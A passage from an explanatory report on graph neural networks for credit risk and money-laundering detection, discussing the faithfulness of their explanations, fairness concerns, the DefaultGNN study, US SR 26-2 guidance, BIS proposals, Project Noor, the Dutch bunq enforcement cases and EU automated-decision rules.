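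Model B could lead to ethnic discrimination. If most people in Paul's district belong to one ethnic group, his address may stand in for ethnicity, and the lender may refuse Maria because of where her family lives. Links can indicate ethnicity even if the lender removes ethnicity and address from the applicant's own data, because people often do business with relatives and neighbours.

One refusal can't show whether the model does this. The lender would have to compare refusal rates and errors between groups, with and without the links. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act make such tests easier by letting firms that use high-risk systems, as well as those that build them, use sensitive data to detect bias where strictly necessary. In the US, deliberately using a district as a substitute for ethnicity would probably still be disparate treatment, but an unintended effect is harder to challenge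 under the new Regulation B.

The lender also cannot assume that the explainer works equally well for every group. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that nobody has systematically studied the fairness of explanations from GraphLIME, an explainer that fits a simple model to a node's neighbourhood.

### Graph models of credit risk

Guarantees were among the first links researchers used to predict defaults. *Prediction defaults for networked-guarantee loans* (2017) built networks of small and medium-sized Chinese firms from bank loan records. Firms with high "authority" scores defaulted more often. If links point from guarantor to borrower, a high authority score means a firm has well-connected guarantors. Perhaps banks demanded more guarantees from weaker firms. A model trained on such data could count an extra guarantor against an applicant, and a notice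 giving that reason would describe the model accurately but baffle the applicant.

Other links may be a model's predictions. *A Review on Graph Neural Network Methods in Financial Applications* (2021) describes work that first predicts which firms supply each other and then uses the predicted network to estimate defaults. A lender could therefore refuse an applicant because of a business relationship that doesn't exist. When a refusal relies on a predicted link, the lender should name the link in its explanation and state that a model inferred it.

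The largest of these studies, *DefaultGNN* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), uses transactions recorded in South Korean electronic tax invoices from 2018 to 2023. The 2021 graph has 985,320 firms and 54.8 million edges, and 0.79% of the firms defaulted within the following year. DefaultGNN processes sales and purchases in two separate networks because a firm can suffer when a customer fails to pay or a supplier fails to deliver. It gives more weight to partners that account for a larger share of the firm's trade.

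They measured performance with the accuracy ratio, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of firms by risk. These are the results for 2021:

| Model | All firms | Firms with no earlier default |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.409 | 0.290 |
| XGBoost | 0.379 | 0.203 |
| XGBoost with counts of defaulted partners | 0.389 | 0.210 |
| Best other graph model | 0.551 | 0.440 |
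| DefaultGNN | 0.583 | 0.472 |

DefaultGNN also outperformed XGBoost and a standard GNN when Kim's team trained all three on 2018 data and tested them on later years. None of the models in the table had access to financial statements, so the results don't show that a GNN beats a scorecard that uses full accounts.

In a test closer to practice, Kim and colleagues combined DefaultGNN's score with the existing model of Techfin Ratings, a Korean credit rating agency, which does use financial data. In a simulation, the share of companies approved rose from 51.57% to 58.52%, while the default rate among them stayed at 0.41%. For sole proprietors, approvals rose from 36.13% to 47.24% and the default rate fell from 0.14% to 0.11%. These increases in approvals amount to about 81,000 more companies and 22,000 more sole proprietors.

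The evidence for the explanations is much weaker. Kim and colleagues scored the edges with integrated gradients and presented two examples. In one, DefaultGNN correctly predicted that a firm would default, while XGBoost rated it safe. An edge scored as influential in that prediction involved a firm two steps away that had previously defaulted. Kim and colleagues report no deletion test or other check that the highlighted edges drove the predictions, and two successes chosen as illustrations can't show how often the explanations are right.

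The results in the table give a reason to check whether "You trade with a firm that defaulted" is the principal reason for a refusal, even if it is the natural reading of the diagram. Counts of defaulted partners closed only about 5% of the gap between XGBoost and DefaultGNN. The GNN's advantage must therefore come largely from something else, such as the size of the transactions, the partners' lines of business or firms further away in the network.

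A default by a company two steps away in the graph would also be a poor reason for refusing a firm credit. The firm's owner may never have heard of the defaulted company, can't correct that company's records and may have no right to know who its trading partners are.

Links to an applicant's own records avoid most of these problems. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) describes a graph that connects applicants to their earlier loans and credit bureau records. Removing the links related to credit history hurt the model's performance the most. This result applies to the model as a whole and can't explain an individual refusal, but a link to an applicant's own unpaid loan would be easy to put into words and to contest.

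*Designing Graph Neural Networks in Compliance with the European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applied GNNExplainer to a small GNN that classified bank customers as good or bad credit risks. It questions whether a picture of the customers who influenced a prediction is a meaningful explanation. Showing only direct neighbours, or only the input fields, made the result easier to understand but left out information. A picture of other customers is of little use to a refused applicant and may disclose those customers' data.

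### Graph explanations or a simpler model

The usual alternative is a scorecard, which adds a fixed number of points for each characteristic. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that these points connect a low score directly to items in the applicant's record. The lender doesn't need an explainer, and the same application always produces the same reasons.

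A scorecard can also include some information from the network. Maria's lender could add a field for whether her guarantor has defaulted in the past five years. If she lost more points on that field than on any other, "your guarantor's credit record" would be an accurate reason for the refusal, without further testing.

Simple models still require a choice of comparison. In an example from *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, revolving credit, such as card debt, became the largest factor when the applicant was compared with approved applicants whose histories of late payment were closer to the applicant's, even though the applicant's record was the same.

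The best argument for a GNN is that it may approve people whom a scorecard would wrongly refuse, and they would probably rather have the loan than a clear explanation of a refusal. The Korean simulation supports this for small businesses with limited financial records. A graph explanation can also identify a specific link, which helps if the link is wrong. Maria couldn't tell from a scorecard field such as "defaults among connected parties: 1" which party it meant.

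For most consumer loans, a scorecard is a better choice than a graph neural network unless the network brings a large gain in approvals or accuracy. The evidence that graph explanations are faithful to the model is too weak to support a legal statement of reasons without further tests on each refusal, such as changing the applicant's data one field at a time. Those tests are more practical for a few thousand business loans than for millions of credit card applications.

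A lender could also keep its scorecard and use the GNN only to approve some applicants the scorecard would refuse. Every applicant the lender refused would then have failed the scorecard, so the lender could take reasons from it in plain words. But if Maria narrowly failed the scorecard and the GNN would have approved her without Paul's default, his default might also be a principal reason, and the notice would then have to include it.

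## Supervisors' rules for fraud and money-laundering models

A bank that suspects a customer of laundering money usually has to hide the suspicion from them, unlike a lender, which must give reasons to an applicant it refuses. So the bank needs explanations mainly for its own staff and for the public supervisors who check their work. Supervisors examine the model's design, testing and monitoring, and the record behind individual alerts and reports.

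### Why banks keep their suspicions secret

A bank that suspects money laundering must report it to a national authority called a financial intelligence unit. US federal law forbids the bank to tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has filed a suspicious activity report, or to disclose information that would reveal the report's existence. EU law has a similar ban to stop suspects from moving the money or destroying evidence before anyone investigates.

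A bank could break the ban by showing a customer a network diagram, even one that doesn't mention a report. If the diagram highlighted two flagged senders to account T, the account's owner would learn that the bank suspects them. A counterfactual explanation would be worse, because it would also show which payments to avoid next time.

Secrecy makes faithful explanations more important because customers who don't know about an alert can't object to a wrong reason, as loan applicants can. Suppose a GNN flags a florist because the bank has confused one of her customers with a known launderer of the same name. The bank may ask her about the payments, but it can't show her the diagram that would let her spot the mistake, so only investigators, validators and supervisors can catch it.

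A suspicious activity report describes people and payments rather than a model's calculation, so an investigator who checks the highlighted transfers and finds a real laundering loop can report it even if the model never used the loop. But US banks must keep the documents supporting a report for five years, and a diagram that influenced the decision may well be one of them. If the diagram was unfaithful to the model, the bank's file will include a false explanation of the alert alongside sound evidence of the crime.

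Banks are often less secretive about fraud models than about money-laundering models. A bank that blocks a card purchase as probable fraud usually asks the cardholder whether the purchase was genuine.

### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued joint guidance on model risk. Model risk is the harm that can follow from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, replaces SR 11-7, the main US guidance on models since 2011. It also replaces a 2021 statement on models used for anti-money-laundering compliance.

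The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in total assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely on many complex models. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This excludes fixed rules without such a theory, such as a rule that raises an alert for every cash deposit above a set amount. A GNN that ranks the resulting alerts still counts as a model.

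A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but applies the principles to other AI models. The guidance therefore covers a GNN that scores payments, but not a language model that turns the scores into a paragraph for investigators, as in NVIDIA's blueprint and the Royal Bank of Canada's cheque system. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to set controls for such tools through their general risk management.

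An explainer may count as a model under the guidance, since methods such as GNNExplainer use statistical theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The guidance doesn't discuss explainers, but a bank that accepts this reading would validate its explainer as well as its GNN.

Validation under the guidance has three parts. A check of conceptual soundness covers the model's design, assumptions and data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, and ongoing monitoring tests whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. Outcomes analysis is difficult for laundering, because a bank seldom learns whether a customer it reported was guilty and may never hear about the launderers it missed. Validation therefore has to rely more on the check of conceptual soundness, and an explanation of the model's predictions could help with that check.

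The agencies mention explanation methods only once, in their advice on that check. They write that for some models, assessments such as "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory. They don't define interpretability measures, require any particular one or ask for evidence that an explanation is faithful.

A bank could also choose benchmarking and never explain an alert. Benchmarking can show that a GNN performs as well as another model, but not that it works for acceptable reasons. The two possible models in Maria's case gave her the same risk score for different reasons, so comparing their scores would have shown no difference.

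Under the guidance, models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier, so a laundering detector should get a more rigorous review than a marketing model. A bank that buys a model may not receive the code or the training data, but sound practice still includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance. The vendor's diagrams can't replace that understanding, because whoever trains a self-explaining network can train it to produce explanations that hide the information it uses.

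### What the guidance can enforce

The guidance sets no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and failure to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. Under a footnote, the agencies can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. Examiners therefore can't criticise a bank merely for having no explainer, but they could act if a model that nobody understood caused the bank to fail to report payments as required by law.

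The US rules used to be more specific about explainability. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, withdrew a 2021 booklet for examiners that covered it directly. According to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), the booklet defined explainability as the extent to which bank staff reasonably understand an AI system's decisions and how it reaches them. If a model's soundness was hard to evaluate, someone had to determine whether it was explainable enough for its use. The booklet also required examiners to assess whether a bank considered explainability when it rated the risk of its models.

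The new guidance has no equivalent to these requirements. More may follow, since the OCC announced that the agencies plan to request information on model risk, particularly on how banks use AI.

### The case for allowing less explainable models

*Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), lists five limitations of explanation methods. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues drew these from research on AI in general, and the paper presents their views, not binding policy. The table pairs each limitation with the closest measurement available for graphs.

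| Limitation | Measurement for graph explanations | Main weakness of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation may not reflect the model's actual decision | Deleting or keeping the highlighted part and rerunning the model | The result depends on how the tester removes edges |
| Small changes to the data can produce a very different explanation | Overlap between the top edges before and after small changes | A wrong explanation can be stable |
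| The explanation may not hold for a wider population | Masking the patterns that a model supposedly uses for a whole class | Researchers have rarely tried it |
| No accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete | Checking explanations against planted patterns | The model may not use the planted pattern |
| A misleading explanation can look plausible | Comparing real explanations with placebos in tests with investigators | The tests used lists of input fields, not network diagrams |

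Research on graphs has therefore produced a test for every item on the list, but none that a supervisor could accept without further questions.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also distinguish explanations of a single output from explanations of a model's overall behaviour. The first kind matters more to individual customers, and the second to developers, validators and regulators. Most edge-score diagrams explain one alert, so a supervisor who receives 50 of them still has to work out whether the model follows an acceptable general rule.

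Few national authorities have guidelines on model risk, and most of those guidelines deal with explainability only implicitly. They differ most on models bought from vendors. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates lets a firm treat a vendor's model as fit for purpose only if the firm fully understands it, while Japan's regulator accepts that validation may have to rely on the best information available. The UAE rule would exclude many products. In a 2024 UK survey, half of responding firms only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

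Under existing guidelines, a model that is hard to explain also tends to get a higher risk rating, which brings stricter requirements, including some that depend on being able to explain the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worry that this could keep banks from using models that would manage risk better.

They suggest first asking developers to justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on simpler ones in a range of scenarios. A supervisor could then go further and allow a model that falls short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would have to consider how risky the model's use is. The bank would also need safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether the outputs are stable, human oversight, stronger data governance and automatic circuit breakers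 that stop the model in extreme situations. If the model could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would have to be ready to stop using it quickly.

The case for accepting a hard-to-explain GNN is stronger in fraud detection than in loan refusals, because a fraud or laundering alert normally goes to a person who can check the payments before anyone acts on it. If such a model found many more launderers, rejecting it for one that is easier to explain would leave more of them undetected.

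But few GNNs in the published comparisons would clearly meet the performance condition. In the tests by Tariq and Hassani and by Nguyen and colleagues, other kinds of model did better than GNNs. A bank's own comparison would also reflect the errors in its labels. If past investigators rarely recognised a certain kind of scheme, a model that detects it could look worse than one that repeats their mistakes.

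Human oversight is also limited because investigators see the alerts a model raises but not the customers it clears, so they can't correct missed cases. The proposed stability tests check the model's outputs. GNNExplainer can highlight different edges on each run even when the GNN gives the same fraud score, so a bank would need to test the explanations separately.

International guidance for insurers, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also summarise, is more cautious and suggests that insurers consider a simpler model when the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations. Both conditions may hold when an insurer uses a GNN to detect fraudulent claims, where a false accusation can leave an honest customer without a payout.

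### Project Noor

Supervisors need their own tools to check a bank's explanations. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* (2025) describes an attempt to build some. The Hub's Hong Kong centre began the project in August 2025 with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. The HKMA's *Calendar of Events 2025* also names the Saudi Central Bank as a partner.

The BIS Innovation Hub plans a prototype that supervisors can use to check a model's transparency, fairness and robustness. It would use explanation methods to show which factors influenced a decision and how sensitive the decision is to changes. The Hub gives mortgages, card limits and fraud flags as examples of decisions but doesn't mention graph models. A tool that scores only input fields, as NVIDIA's blueprint does, would miss the links between accounts.

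Noor has no published results yet. In a September news report, *金管局夥多國開發AI工具包 下季測試明年推出*, 李 (2026) writes that the HKMA's chief executive, Eddie Yue, expects tests in the last quarter of 2026 and a launch early in 2027. Yue described the toolkit as a way for the industry to assess the reliability and explainability of AI applications, so banks as well as supervisors may use it.

The project does not aim to prescribe definitive standards, and banks will remain responsible for explaining their own models. It could still have a large influence, because if several supervisors ran the same tests, banks would probably choose explainers that did well on them. The project would need to check its tests against models whose workings are known, because flawed tests would give the wrong explainers high scores.

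### The bunq cases in the Netherlands

Two disputes between the Dutch online bank bunq and the country's central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), show how a supervisor treats automated monitoring. The first was about bunq's method. The bank assigned new retail customers a "regular user profile", built with data analysis and AI, and asked questions only when a customer's behaviour no longer fitted it. The profile included limits such as an age of 18 to 60, up to 150 payments a month and a maximum balance of €10,000, according to Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*.

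DNB held that a standard profile gave bunq too little information about what each customer wanted the account for, and in 2019 it ordered the bank to change its approach. On 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases, sided with bunq on this point. Dutch law requires a bank to determine the purpose of a customer relationship but doesn't prescribe a method. Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed* explains that the tribunal therefore also rejected DNB's claim that a shared profile made adequate monitoring impossible.

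bunq did not win on everything. DNB (2022) pointed out that the tribunal had upheld its findings on the sources of customers' money, the identification of companies' ultimate owners and the checks on politically exposed persons, such as ministers.

Bird & Bird conclude that Dutch banks may make greater use of machine learning in monitoring. That is a fair reading, but the judgment gives little help with explaining a GNN. An alert that depends on hundreds of weighted links needs a separate explanation, unlike one triggered when a customer exceeds a profile's limit of 150 payments.

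The second dispute was about the quality of the monitoring and its records. DNB examined 36 customer files and found that ongoing monitoring fell short in 24. In May 2025 it fined bunq €2.6 million, based on four high-risk customers between January 2021 and May 2022. DNB upheld the fine that October in its decision on bunq's objection, *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025).

During the investigation, DNB told bunq that its files lacked the reasons for alerts, the grounds on which staff had handled them, and any visible follow-up after reports to the financial intelligence unit. bunq argued that a missing record doesn't prove that nobody reviewed an alert. DNB accepted that it had to prove the violation, but replied that a customer file must show that the bank did its duty, and that the bank bears the risk of poor records.

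DNB did not specify what form the rationale for an alert should take, so a bank that uses a GNN could file a highlighted subgraph. But if the subgraph looks plausible but misrepresents the model, the supervisor would receive a false reason for the alert, which is harder to notice than a missing one.

The diagram also can't justify closing the alert. DNB expects an investigation deep enough to establish, from concrete and objective information, whether the customer's behaviour has a plausible explanation. Such information could include an invoice that matches a large transfer, but not a low edge score.

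The decision also covers missed alerts. bunq's system raised none for one customer, despite a striking pattern of transactions for someone so young. For two others, it flagged some payments but missed comparable ones, including some that were much larger. DNB accepted that no system catches everything, but it expected staff to correct such gaps by considering the customer's whole history when they reviewed an alert. For a GNN, this argues against giving investigators only the highlighted subgraph, because they are more likely to find payments the model missed if they also see the low-scoring ones.

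DNB had itself used an isolation forest, a model that looks for unusual cases, to help choose which private customers' files to examine. bunq complained that the model was prone to bias and a black box. DNB answered that the model only flagged files that might be important, and that its supervisors made the final selection and judged the files themselves. A bank could defend a GNN in the same way, provided its investigators reach their own conclusions from the payments.

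### Automated decisions under EU law

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses exempts fraud detection in its entry on credit scoring and has no entry for a bank's own monitoring for money laundering. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the right to an explanation in Article 86, therefore do not normally apply to a bank's laundering detector. They could apply if the bank reused the detector's scores to decide who gets a loan, because the system would then help to assess creditworthiness.

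The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, fills part of the gap. It applies from 10 July 2027. Article 76 allows banks to make decisions using automated processes, including AI, on three conditions:

| Condition | Consequence for a GNN |
|---|---|
| The system may use only data that the bank obtained through its customer checks and monitoring under the regulation | The bank must check the source of every kind of node and edge, such as shared devices or purchased company data |
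| A person must meaningfully intervene in certain decisions, including whether to accept or keep a customer and whether to change the level of checks | The reviewer needs enough information to disagree with the model |
| The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion | The bank must separate its reasons for the decision from anything that would reveal a report |

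The second condition lists decisions about customers, and closing an alert is not one of them. A bank might therefore argue that a GNN can close low-risk alerts without human review. The bank would still have to monitor its customers properly, and the bunq fine shows that a supervisor can assess the quality of that monitoring as well as the number of alerts.

The third condition is the hardest to apply. Suppose a bank reports a customer and then closes the account, partly because of a GNN's score. The customer can ask why the account was closed, but not whether there was a report. If the main reason was a transfer that also appears in the report, an accurate explanation might reveal the report, while a vague one might leave the customer nothing to challenge. The article doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be or set a test of whether it reflects the model.

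### No threshold for faithful graph explanations

No authority appears to have set a minimum faithfulness score for graph explanations. SR 26-2, the EU regulation and the published plans for Noor do not include one. Singapore is also unlikely to impose a single minimum. Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026) reports that the country's October 2026 guidelines let financial institutions vary their approach to AI according to their risks.

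Supervisors would find it hard to write a threshold because the result can depend on how the bank removes the rest of the graph. Suppose a supervisor required the highlighted subgraph alone to reproduce the model's score to within 0.1. Account M's diagram would pass if the bank silenced R's message but fail if it deleted R's edge, so a bank free to choose the method could choose the one that passes.

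Requiring a minimum effect from removing the highlighted edges has the same problem. The diagram for account T, which shows both flagged senders, would pass easily if the test removed both edges at once, but would score close to zero on the robust version of the test, which makes small random cuts. No diagram for account K could pass, because removing existing payments can't cancel an alert about a missing salary.

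The supervisor would also have to limit the diagram's size, since highlighting the whole receptive field reproduces the model's score perfectly. A more workable rule would require banks to disclose how they removed edges, how many edges the diagram shows, and how the same number of randomly chosen edges scored. An examiner could then check whether the diagram's edges score better than random ones and compare explanations from banks that use the same test.
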